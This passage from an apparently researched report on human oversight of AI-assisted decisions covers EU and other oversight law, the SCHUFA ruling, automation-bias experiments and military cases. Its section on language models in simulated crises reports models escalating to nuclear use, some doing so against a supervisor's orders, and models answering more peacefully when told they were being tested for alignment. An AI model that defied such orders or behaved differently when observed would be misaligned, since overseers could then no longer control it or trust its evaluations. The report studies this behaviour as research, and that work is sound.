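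The US budget office's memo M-25-21, from April 2025, classes federal AI as "high-impact" if its output is a "principal basis" for a decision with significant effects on people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees the decision. Agencies had a year to start testing such systems before use, training their operators, and providing suitable human oversight. Officials can waive these requirements, and the memo gives the public no right to sue.

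The Council of Europe, a human rights organization with 46 member states, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. It binds only states that ratify it. They must provide for oversight suited to the risks and ensure that people receive enough information to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" an AI system. Because the convention includes decisions "informed by" AI, this right also covers decisions that a human signed. States mostly decide for themselves how to provide oversight.

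UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI is not binding, but 193 countries adopted it. It calls for "final human determination" where a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death. That phrase covers only authorization. The recommendation also calls for a person or legal entity to be responsible at every stage of an AI system's life cycle, but these are not the stages of a decision.

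| Text and its force | Sensing | Assessment | Option generation | Authorization | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 (binding law) | Silent | Implied | Silent | Named | Silent |
| UK Act, general test (binding law) | Silent | Implied | Silent | Named | Silent |
| UK Act, intelligence services (binding law) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |
| EU AI Act, Article 14, general duties (law, not yet applicable) | Implied | Named | Named | Implied | Implied |
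| EU AI Act, two-person rule (law, not yet applicable) | Silent | Named | Silent | Silent | Silent |
| Canada's directive, upper two levels (binds departments) | Implied | Implied | Implied | Named | Silent |
| US memo M-25-21 (binds agencies) | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Implied |
| Council of Europe convention (binds states that ratify it) | Silent | Implied | Implied | Implied | Silent |
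| UNESCO recommendation (no binding force) | Silent | Silent | Silent | Named | Silent |

### The Digital Omnibus

Article 14 of the AI Act was due to apply from August 2, 2026. Days before then, the EU postponed it through the AI part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant to simplify its digital laws. The article will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, including those used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement, from December 2, 2027, according to the National Law Review. It will apply to systems built into products such as machinery from August 2, 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope.

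The amendment seems to have changed when the oversight duties start but not what they require. In *Digital Omnibus Package on Artificial Intelligence adopted*, the Slovenian regulator AKOS says the changes mainly concern deadlines, the powers of supervisory authorities and legal clarity. According to the reference site *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the EU withdrew nothing already in force and prohibited two more practices. Still, the EU's most detailed rule on human oversight of upstream stages will not bind anyone until December 2027, and agencies can keep buying and installing systems until then.

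The part of the omnibus that would amend the GDPR is still being negotiated. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, criticized the proposal for moving away from a general ban on solely automated decisions. By March 2026, a first compromise among member states appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure, and the digital rights network EDRi welcomed this in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

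A smaller change was still in the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), a draft from June, which keeps the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision but loosens the exception for contracts. At present, lawyers can argue that automation isn't "necessary" for a contract if a clerk could make the decision. Under the draft, a bank could rely on the exception even if one of its employees could have made the same decision.

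The Council of the EU announced in *Digital rulebook* (2026) that the member states had settled their position on October 21. The next day, White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that talks could start only once the European Parliament had agreed on its own position. Article 22 therefore still applies in its original wording. MLex's *Data intermediation, Data Act expanded in EU lawmakers' Digital Omnibus draft report* (2026) reports that a joint draft from two of Parliament's committees largely kept earlier proposals for safeguards on automated decisions. None of these proposals appears to change what counts as a "decision", a question the EU's highest court answered in 2023.

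### SCHUFA

SCHUFA is a German credit agency that scores people on how likely they are to repay their debts and supplies the scores to banks and other businesses. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the case as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her. SCHUFA disclosed her score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its business partners made the decisions.

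Developers of decision-support systems could give the same answer, and it isn't a frivolous one, because it was the lender that refused the loan.

A German court asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a credit score could itself be an automated decision. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA, the CJEU worked through the three conditions of Article 22 of the GDPR: there must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects.

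The GDPR doesn't define "decision". The Court relied on a passage in the preamble under which a decision "may include a measure" that significantly affects someone, and held that the concept is broad enough to include the result of a credit calculation.

SCHUFA's scoring easily met the automation condition, because it was a form of profiling and the German court had described it in its question as automated.

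The Court judged the score's effects by what lenders did with it. The German court had found that an insufficient score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The score therefore affected applicants significantly, even though SCHUFA itself did not refuse any loans. The Court concluded that producing a score is itself a decision if the score plays "a determining role" in whether someone gets credit.

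The Court tested for automation at SCHUFA, which produced the score, and looked at the bank only to find out how much the score mattered. If a bank employee signs the refusal of an application, the signature therefore counts only as evidence of the score's influence, not as human involvement in the decision.

The CJEU also had a practical reason for its conclusion. If the score were only a "preparatory act", SCHUFA would not have to explain it to applicants, because SCHUFA would have made no decision, and the bank could not explain it, because it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it. Companies could then avoid Article 22 by splitting a decision between them.

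The ruling allows credit scoring of this kind only if one of the exceptions in Article 22 applies. The law firm Michalsons notes that the case went back to the German court to decide whether national law provided one. That court had already expressed doubts, because the German statute regulated the use of scores but not their production.

In terms of the five stages, the Court found that a decision can occur during assessment. For scores that lenders follow, the mark for assessment under Article 22 should therefore change from "implied" to "named". The same reasoning would probably cover option generation, for example if officers almost always accept a case system's recommendation to suspend a payment.

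### What it means to draw strongly on a score

The ruling applies where a third party "draws strongly" on a score, but the Court gave no threshold. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal scholars, was less certain than the Court that a credit score is a decision. It also noted that the Court relied on the German court's description of how lenders behave. If lenders had refused 60 percent of applicants with poor scores rather than almost all of them, the outcome would have been much harder to predict.

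The test also makes a score's legal status depend on how each bank uses it, which SCHUFA may not know. If one bank rejects every applicant with a low score and another treats the score as one of ten factors, the score is a decision at the first bank but only information at the second.

Lawyers differ on how much a human reviewer still helps. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* emphasizes that any people involved at the banks followed the scores in almost all cases, so their involvement made no difference. A commentary on Mondaq argues that the rules don't apply if a person at the bank really decides, after "real reflection and deliberation". These positions are compatible, because a reviewer who reflects on each case will sometimes depart from the score, and if that happens often enough, the bank no longer draws strongly on it.

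A high rate of agreement doesn't prove that reviewers have stopped thinking. If a score is right 98 times in 100, a careful officer will agree with it about 98 times, and so will an officer who never reads the file. The two differ only when the score is wrong. A court would need to know what reviewers do with bad scores, and it can't learn that from the total numbers of approvals and refusals.

SCHUFA involved two separate companies, but a benefit agency may both score claims and decide them. The argument about a gap between companies is weaker for such an agency, which has all the information. Two weeks after the EU judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court nevertheless applied it to a single agency, the country's employment service, which had software that estimated job seekers' chances of finding work. A lower court had found no automated decision because advisers made the final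 decision. The higher court overturned that judgment because it mattered how far the advisers' decisions actually depended on the estimate.

### Explaining the score

The CJEU's next major ruling on credit scores, in February 2025, dealt with what a person can find out about an automated decision. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by the firm Dun & Bradstreet Austria. An Austrian court found that the firm had not given the customer "meaningful information about the logic involved", as the GDPR requires, and another court then asked the CJEU what the firm had to provide.

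According to the CJEU's press release *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a company must describe the procedure it actually applied, so that the person can understand which personal data it used and how. For example, it might tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Handing over the algorithm isn't enough, because few people could understand it. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show that information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. The title of a Swiss commentary from CDBF summarizes the result: *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm but must explain it*.

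This duty can expose errors at the sensing stage, a stage that the human control rules mostly neglect. If the agency told the housing claimant that the score would have been low without the wages recorded for one month, the claimant, who is best placed to check the data, would immediately see that the record was wrong.

Some models, though, are hard to explain even for their developers. *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* (Mike, 2026) draws on the SCHUFA ruling and national case law to argue that companies need explainable AI to meet the article's transparency obligations. That could exclude some accurate models from uses covered by Article 22. The credit industry has started to adapt. SCHUFA reformed its score in 2026, and PwC Legal discusses the two EU rulings among the legal reasons for the change.

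### Building 37 under the SCHUFA test

The SCHUFA test could also show whether a military's software or its officers choose the targets. In the earlier example, an officer approved the 37th of 200 buildings on the software's list, and that approval kept the attack outside the rules on autonomous weapons.

Data protection rights belong to people, not buildings, so suppose the software instead ranks 200 people as probable enemy commanders from their phone records and movements. Each ranking evaluates a person's behavior, so it is profiling. If no analyst helps produce the list, the processing is solely automated. Being on the list could significantly affect someone, provided the officers draw strongly on it.

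The answer therefore depends on what the officers do. If they study the video and intercepts for each person and reject 70 of the 200 because the evidence is weak, the list informs their decision, and a promise of human authorization is accurate. If they spend twenty seconds on each name and approve 196, the list probably plays a determining role. By the Court's reasoning, the software would then have made the decision when it produced the list, and the officers' approvals would only be evidence of the list's influence.

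Officers could object that they approve nearly every name because the software is good, and an investigator couldn't refute them from the approval rate alone. The investigator would have to find out what they did with the names that turned out to be wrong, which may be impossible after an attack.

In war, too, one can find the decision by asking which step determines the outcome, rather than whose name is on the order. The rest of Article 22 would transfer badly, because a target can't give consent or sign a contract, and no military will invite a person to contest a strike in advance.

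The method is harder to apply to nuclear weapons, because "in almost all cases" requires a series of cases. No president has had to decide on a launch with an AI assessment available. Exercises could supply some evidence, but leaders may behave differently when they know the attack isn't real.

No court appears to have been asked to apply the test to a target list, mainly because the laws that contain the test exclude defense or national security. The GDPR doesn't cover activities outside the scope of EU law, such as national security. The AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes, the Council of Europe's convention excludes national defense, and M-25-21 doesn't apply to national security systems.

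People on a target list also face practical obstacles. They rarely know that they are on it, and their relatives can't find out whether software put them there, because the evidence is secret. OQ, by contrast, knew that a lender had refused her and where the lender got its information.

In the United States, two journalists came closest to getting a court to consider how an alleged list of people to kill was made, but no judge reached that question. In 2017 Ahmad Zaidan and Bilal Abdul Kareem sued the government, alleging that it had put them on such a list. Their complaint suggested that software analyzing communications data had played a part. A judge dismissed Zaidan's claim because he had not plausibly shown that he was on the list. Kareem's claim survived at first, but the judge later dismissed it after the government invoked state secrets. In 2021 an appeals court ruled that Kareem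 had not plausibly shown that the United States had targeted him.

A war crimes trial could raise the issue differently, since Additional Protocol I requires those who "plan or decide upon" an attack to verify its targets. Because the duty covers planning, prosecutors wouldn't need to prove that the list was already the decision. They would have to show what the officers could have checked and whether they did.

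## What experiments show about people who decide on machine advice

A government that promises only human authorization relies on the approver to notice a machine's mistakes at earlier stages. Studies of how often people notice such mistakes have produced widely different results. In one experiment, students obeyed about two-thirds of a computer's wrong instructions. In another, future US Army officers followed an algorithm's wrong advice about one time in twelve.

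### Students in a flight simulator

Much of the early research on automation bias took place in simulated cockpits. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of highly computerized aircraft and distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

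In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka measured both kinds with 80 undergraduates. The students used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half also had a monitoring aid that announced events and told them which button to press. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent six times and gave a wrong instruction six times. The students knew that the aid could fail and that the gauges were always right.

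Students who had the aid overlooked an average of 2.44 of the six events it missed, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Students with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions. Only one student followed none, and nearly a quarter followed all six.

The students obeyed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy, guessing that about 82 percent of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94 percent. This is a problem for any policy that relies on warning people that a system makes mistakes, because these students already believed that the aid made more mistakes than it did.

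Students who had the aid still performed better overall, responding correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for the others. That is a good reason to keep the aid for routine work, but a weaker one in missile warning, where a single wrong instruction could outweigh years of correct ones.

A pledge of human approval can help with only one of these two kinds of error. A person who authorizes a strike at least has a chance to catch a wrong recommendation, but if a sensor system fails to report something, nobody asks for authorization.

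### Friend or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, gave a military task to a much larger group of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had seven or ten seconds to look at an aircraft and decide from its wings and tail whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. In most rounds they then received a recommendation from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in testing.

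Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice. Much of this reliance on advice was sensible, since people often switched from a wrong answer to a right one. With AI advice, the estimated rate of switching was 20 percent among people who knew least about AI, 25 percent among those with some background, and 16 percent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which a little knowledge makes people overconfident. It fits their theory, but the rise of five percentage points is modest.

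The participants were also bad at the task, correctly identifying an average of 2.65 of five practice aircraft. That is barely better than chance, so they had good reason to take advice. They still had to judge which advice to take, and a background in AI seemed to help with this. Among participants who had done poorly in practice, accuracy in using the algorithm's advice rose from about 50 percent to nearly 70 percent as their AI background increased.

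For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

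The cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9 percent of these rounds, compared with 9.0 percent for the public. Those percentages are low partly because the AI was right in many of the rounds. Kahn and colleagues estimated that when the AI was wrong, cadets followed its advice 8.3 percent of the time and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for differences such as age, practice scores and trust in AI.

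The cadets also paid more attention than the public to how well tested their adviser was. They switched in 8.5 percent of rounds when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and in 4.6 percent when it was still in testing. The public's rates barely differed between the two cases.

This is the best evidence here that trained people can catch a machine's mistakes, but it is less clear that training is the cause. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice aircraft right, compared with 52 percent for the public, who had taken the survey three years earlier, when people had less experience with AI. Adjusting for practice scores deals with part of this problem. But in the same analysis, people's background in AI did not predict whether they followed wrong advice, so knowledge of AI may not be what protected the cadets. Kahn and colleagues think military education is a plausible explanation but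 accept that they can't prove it.

### From a wrong classification to a missile

A person who accepts a wrong classification might still hesitate before acting on it. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) measured these two steps separately in a simulated drone mission.

In the first experiment, 135 participants watched eight images flash past, each with a symbol showing whether the place contained enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which kind it was. A humanoid robot, either physically present or projected on a screen, agreed or disagreed with their answer. The robot had said when introducing itself that it could be wrong, and had stressed that the decisions were theirs. Participants did not know that its opinions were random. They could then change their answer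 before choosing whether to fire a missile.

When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 percent of the time. In 62 percent of disagreements, their final choice to fire or withdraw contradicted their first identification. In this experiment, the robot's influence extended to the decision to fire, which could have served as a second check on the identification. The 62 percent figure may be slightly higher because some participants withheld the missile while still believing they saw enemies.

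Participants had identified 72 percent of the images correctly before they heard from the robot. When it disagreed, their accuracy fell to 54 percent. If they had reversed right and wrong answers at the same rate, it would have fallen to about 46 percent. They were more likely to reverse a wrong answer than a right one, so they kept some judgment of their own.

Participants also became about 16 percent more confident when the robot agreed with them, though its agreement contained no information. An officer in a command post who feels surer because the software agrees may likewise have no better grounds for the decision than before.

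In all these identification tasks, participants gave an answer before they saw any advice. The officer in the earlier example who approves building 37 starts with the software's conclusion and may never form a separate view. The officer could therefore depend more on the software than these participants did, but neither Horowitz and Kahn nor Holbrook and colleagues compared the two sequences.

### Explanations and the rejection of sound advice

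A person can also undermine a good system by overruling it. Psychologists call it algorithm aversion when people prefer their own judgment despite evidence that the algorithm is more reliable. In the rounds that Kahn and colleagues counted, cadets rejected correct AI advice 44 percent of the time and the public 45 percent. Both groups did this far more often than they followed wrong advice, and the cadets' advantage over the public disappeared.

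The measure is crude because it counts everyone who didn't switch, whether they distrusted the AI or were confident in their first answer. Still, it is a reason not to treat every override as proof of effective control. If software correctly identifies a building as a clinic and an officer insists that it is a command post, people may die because of the officer's decision, even though the officer is in control.

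Explanations are a popular remedy, and several civilian laws require them. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) tested whether explanations help people tell good advice from bad. Participants who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer in 48 percent of cases when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. They could therefore tell the difference only to some extent.

People with experience of AI accepted 32 percent of the wrong answers, compared with 40 percent for those without it. With one type of explanation, participants without such experience switched to the AI's answer 77 percent of the time when it was right and 73 percent when it was wrong. The explanation mostly persuaded them to accept the answer, whether or not it was correct. A rule that requires software to explain its conclusions could therefore increase reliance on it without improving people's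 judgment.

| Experiment | People | What the figure counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skitka | 40 students with the aid | Wrong instructions that they followed | 65% |
| Holbrook and colleagues | 135 participants | Identifications that they reversed after random disagreement | 58% |
| *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* | Participants whose first choice was right | Switches to a wrong AI answer | 34% |
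| Kahn and colleagues | 702 members of the public | Wrong advice that they followed (estimate) | 18% |
| Kahn and colleagues | 236 West Point cadets | Wrong advice that they followed (estimate) | 8% |

These percentages measure slightly different things, so they can't be averaged into a general rate of automation bias. Differences in how easily participants could check the advice probably explain part of the spread. The cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had to rely on their memory of an image shown for less than a second. Skitka's students could see the correct gauges but were busy with the joystick. An officer with the raw data, the skill to interpret them and enough time resembles the cadets, while one who sees only a risk score is worse placed to check it than anyone in the table.

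More reliable software may also weaken the human check. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review of research on automation bias, which found that people made more automation-bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. Greater accuracy can still reduce the number of errors that get through. If a system errs six times in 100 and people accept two-thirds of its errors, four get through, while if a better system errs once and people accept everything, one does. But the reviewer contributes nothing in the second case, and a government that cites the reviewer as its safeguard is relying on the software.

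Removing a faulty system may not immediately restore independent judgment. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* describes experiments in which people who had worked with a biased AI kept making its mistakes after they lost access to it, and extended the bias to ambiguous cases. A military that planned to fall back on its human analysts might find they had learned the software's errors.

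People seem more skeptical when the advice concerns morality. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of military dilemmas, participants questioned whether a robot adviser understood right and wrong, and none reported following it blindly. But these are the participants' own accounts of their reasoning. Holbrook's participants also took their decisions seriously, yet they still deferred to a robot whose opinions were random.

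### The stages that experiments leave out

The experiments mainly tested assessment. The missed events in Skitka's work come closest to a failure of sensing, and Holbrook and colleagues added a decision to fire. None tested false input data, like the payroll record in the benefit claim.

In the harder rounds of the aircraft task, one of the three identifying features was completely hidden, so participants could not always verify the advice. Horowitz and Kahn found that people switched only about three percentage points more often in these rounds. Kahn and colleagues left the harder rounds out of their count of automation bias, because a person who can't check advice can't be blamed for failing to check it. That is a sound way to study bias, but an official who authorizes an action after machines have done everything else may also be unable to check the advice, and the figures for cadets would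 not include the resulting mistakes.

The experiments leave an even larger gap in the evidence on option generation. No participant received a list from which software had removed a reasonable choice. Someone who gets three plans for a strike and none for waiting could examine all three carefully and never consider waiting. The experiments don't show how often people would notice the missing plan.

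### Language models in simulated crises

Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could both interpret intelligence and draft options. Most experiments with them in military settings have no human decision-maker, so they show what a model advises or does, but not whether a person would follow its advice.

Two studies from 2024 set the direction of this research. Rivera and colleagues put five models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, in charge of invented countries. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), all five escalated at first. Peaceful actions were more common overall, but most of the models occasionally took violent or nuclear ones. Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a US–China wargame without nuclear options. They found that the models could be more aggressive than the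 experts and were strongly affected by changes in the scenario.

Those models are now old, but some later ones also escalate. A 2025 study by Xu and colleagues, which the same paper summarizes, tested 12 models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and o1. Some deployed nuclear weapons in simulations even against a supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not remove the risk.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. Each turn, a model announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The actions ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Claude reached tactical nuclear use or beyond in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. All-out nuclear war was rare. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice because a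 rule that simulated accidents escalated an already extreme choice.

Eight of the available actions were concessions, from a minimal one to complete surrender, and no model ever chose one. When the models de-escalated, they only reduced the violence. A leader in a crisis may need a way to give something up, and a model that never selects concessions might also rank them last when listing options.

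GPT-5.2 escalated to tactical nuclear use in 17 percent of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline. Payne notes that only certain scenarios had deadlines, so other features of those scenarios could have contributed to the difference.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, came closer to testing advice. They asked eight models to recommend a course of action in 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and repeated every question five times. No model recommended using nuclear weapons in more than 2 percent of its answers on escalation. The models recommended nuclear threats much more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers depending on the model.

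Jensen and colleagues asked each escalation question five times, and all five answers agreed for only 43 percent of the prompts, although they shuffled the order of the options. For 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. An officer who asked only once could not tell that the same question might produce the opposite recommendation if asked again.

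The answers also varied with the country being advised. Averaged across models, 31 percent of answers for North Korea included a nuclear threat or nuclear use, compared with 10 percent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues caution that some of these differences may be appropriate, since states have different nuclear doctrines.

They also checked how much their fixed lists of answers shaped the results. In a small sample, they added "None of the above" and let the models propose something else. The arms control scenarios had originally offered only a choice of whether to cooperate. Models chose the new option in 14 of 24 of these cases and proposed conditional cooperation every time. A fixed list might also deprive human decision-makers of options they would prefer, though this check tested only models.

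### One model, opposite advice

GPT-5.2 almost never recommended a nuclear strike in tests by Jensen and colleagues, but the same model launched in 93 to 100 percent of runs in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026).

The difference comes from the task. Touchent presented a board game in which GPT-5.2 advised the only country with nuclear weapons, a launch guaranteed victory, and retaliation was impossible. Touchent told the model that the leadership expected to win and did not mention civilians or ethics. Launching was the best move by design, so the result is poor evidence that the model would advise a real government to attack, but it strongly suggests that whoever words the question has great influence over the answer.

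The language of the prompt could change the advice. In the version where the nuclear-armed country was already winning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 percent of the English runs and none of the Japanese ones. Five of the nine models launched in most runs whatever the language. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons contain more about their victims, which is plausible but hard to confirm without access to the training data.

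Newer models respond to framing as well. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) tested eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the prompt primed them for coercion, while emphasizing norms strongly reduced escalation.

In the geopolitical simulations of *LLMs as Strategic Actors* (2026), both the human participants and the models escalated, choosing more severe actions in the second round than in the first. A simulation without a human comparison group can therefore make ordinary crisis behavior look unique to machines.

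The tests may also make models look safer than they are. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average was 21. When Chupilkin added one sentence telling the models that they were being tested for alignment with human values, all 20 became less willing, and the average fell to 7.

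The factor with the largest effect on the models' answers also changed. Without the sentence, it was the chance of success for 17 models, and with the sentence, it was civilian casualties for 12. A ministry that tested a model in an obvious safety exercise might approve it for reasons that did not apply once it was in use.

These studies don't show a clear trend toward restraint or aggression. They use different scenarios and scales, and none tests successive generations of the same models on one fixed set of crises. In all of them, though, recommendations depend heavily on the prompt. If a government lets language models draft options, the person who writes the prompts helps generate those options.

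### Public attitudes

People outside the military object most to machines that kill without human intervention. For *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch surveyed 9,000 people in nine countries, including China, Germany and the United States, about six military uses of AI. Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as automation increased. In every country, an AI system that finds and destroys enemy units by itself had the least support. Respondents were more accepting of AI that identifies targets for air strikes or suggests ways to attack, so public opinion puts less pressure on governments to extend pledges of human control to these earlier stages. The survey measured what people find appropriate, not whether human approval works.

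### From the laboratory to a command post

Laboratory results apply more readily to a targeting cell, the team that reviews and approves targets, than to a head of state. Horowitz and Kahn chose aircraft identification partly because relatively junior personnel do this kind of work. A targeting cell also handles many similar cases, as the study's participants did, so an average error rate is at least meaningful for its work.

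The differences could raise or lower that rate. Officers have more training than most participants, can consult colleagues, and know that their mistakes may kill people. They may also be tired, under pressure to approve targets quickly, and used to months of correct recommendations. Some reports from Gaza described reviews lasting only seconds, though others dispute them. In the experiments, the advice was often wrong, which gave participants more reason to stay alert.

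Tests of individuals also don't measure the effect of orders. Kahn and colleagues point out that if a military's procedures direct staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from the organization and would not count as an individual's automation bias. A cell of well-calibrated officers could still approve bad targets because they followed instructions. Researchers would need to study whole teams under realistic rules to detect this.

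For a head of state, even the direction of the effect is uncertain. A leader may face the decision only once in a lifetime, with no practice rounds. That leader could be far more cautious than a student who loses nothing by guessing wrong, and the Soviet officer who disbelieved a computer's missile warning in 1983 shows that people under enormous pressure can doubt a machine. But that officer worked at the warning post, while a president usually has no gauge or image to compare the warning with. The cadets did well on rounds in which they could check the aircraft for themselves, so their results support confidence in the officers who see the sensor data much more than in the leader who authorizes the response.

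## What happened where machines did the earlier stages

Outside the laboratory, people have approved or rejected machine assessments for decades. Six cases are documented well enough to show which stages machines performed, who made the decision and where it went wrong. Such cases can prove that a type of failure occurs, and often show how it happens, but they can't show how frequently, because inquiries investigate disasters and no one reports it when an officer approves a correct recommendation or quietly rejects a wrong one. The sources are also uneven, ranging from a royal commission that could compel witnesses to officers who spoke anonymously to a reporter.

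### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On the night of September 26, 1983, Stanislav Petrov was the officer on duty at the command center near Moscow that ran Oko, a new network of early-warning satellites. The satellites did the sensing, and a computer made the first assessment, which was that the United States had launched one missile and then four more. The system rated the warning highly reliable. Petrov's job was to tell his superiors whether to believe it, and he didn't believe it himself. He couldn't authorize a launch, which was up to the Soviet leadership.

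He reported a false alarm. In later interviews he explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he didn't fully trust such a new system, and that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He also said he had been far from certain. The satellites had apparently mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for rocket exhaust.

The public learned of the incident in the 1990s from Petrov and from Yury Votintsev, a retired general who had commanded Soviet missile defense. The Soviet military never published an inquiry, so the evidence is mostly personal testimony. In 2006 Russia's mission to the UN said one officer could not have started or prevented a nuclear war, because a launch decision would have required confirmation from several systems. That is plausible, and Petrov may have prevented a dangerous scare in the Kremlin rather than a war.

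The Lima statement of 2024 would not protect Petrov's post, because a government could keep that promise even if software passed every alarm straight to the leader. The French, British and American formula on "informing and executing" would cover the post if the government counted checking a warning as a "critical" action. Paragraph 1 of resolution 80/23 would cover the whole warning system if "command, control and communications" includes satellites, but the resolution is only a recommendation.

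### Patriot missiles in Iraq, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air defense batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. They hit a British Tornado on March 23, killing both crew members, and a US Navy F/A-18 on April 2, killing its pilot. Patriot's radar and computers detect objects, classify them and propose which to engage, so machines carried out all the stages before the decision to fire.

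In the Tornado case, the battery's crew authorized the shot. A British military board of inquiry found that the software had classified the aircraft as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The criteria for that class of missile were very broad, and the Tornado's flight path fit them. The crew had about a minute to decide. They got no reply to the identification signal sent to the aircraft, and they could not draw on the wider air defense network because part of the battery's communications equipment had not arrived.

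The human role in the second case was even smaller. According to Paul Scharre's book *Army of None* (2018), batteries kept their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. When the system showed an incoming ballistic missile, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready" but gave no order to fire. The battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready, and the officer had thereby authorized the engagement without meaning to.

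Like the British board, the US Defense Science Board, an official panel of outside experts, examined Patriot's performance. It published a summary in 2005. The panel found that the operating procedure was largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software, and it recommended giving operators more involvement and control. It also credited Patriot with nine successful engagements of ballistic missiles, eight certain and one probable. Speed was the reason for automating the system, and a slower procedure might have let one of those missiles through.

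The Pentagon's current directive on autonomy in weapon systems applies to Patriot. It requires clear procedures, training and a design that allows for human judgment, all of which were weak in 2003. But the directive exempts supervised defenses against incoming missiles from senior review, and Patriot would probably qualify. A human approved the destruction of the Tornado, so a promise to keep a human in the loop would not have saved it.

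### Target lists in Gaza

In *'Lavender'*, published by +972 Magazine and Local Call in April 2024, Yuval Abraham reported that the Israeli army had used software to choose people to kill in Gaza. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said a program called Lavender scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at its peak marked about 37,000 people as suspected militants. Another program alerted officers when a marked man entered his family's home, and a third, the Gospel, recommended buildings as targets. Software thus did much of the work at all three upstream stages.

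Officers authorized the strikes, and one described spending about 20 seconds on each name, mostly to confirm that the person was male. The army had reportedly checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found that Lavender was right about 90 percent of the time. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people did not belong on it, and a reviewer who checked only their sex would have found few of them.

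The Israeli army denied much of this. It told The Guardian that it did not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently. The denial of a predictive tool is hard to reconcile with a 2023 public lecture in which the head of AI at the army's signals intelligence unit described software that finds people who resemble known militants. But the lecture does not show how long officers spent on each name. That figure comes from anonymous testimony, and no official inquiry appears to have tested it.

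Both accounts agree that a person formally made the decision. A pledge of human authorization would therefore have changed nothing, and the Geneva draft on autonomous weapons would not apply either. Additional Protocol I does cover the stage that failed, because it requires doing everything feasible to verify a target. Israel has not joined the protocol, but the ICRC considers this duty part of customary law, which binds every state. The disputed 20 seconds would be central to any argument over whether officers had done what was feasible.

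### The school in Minab

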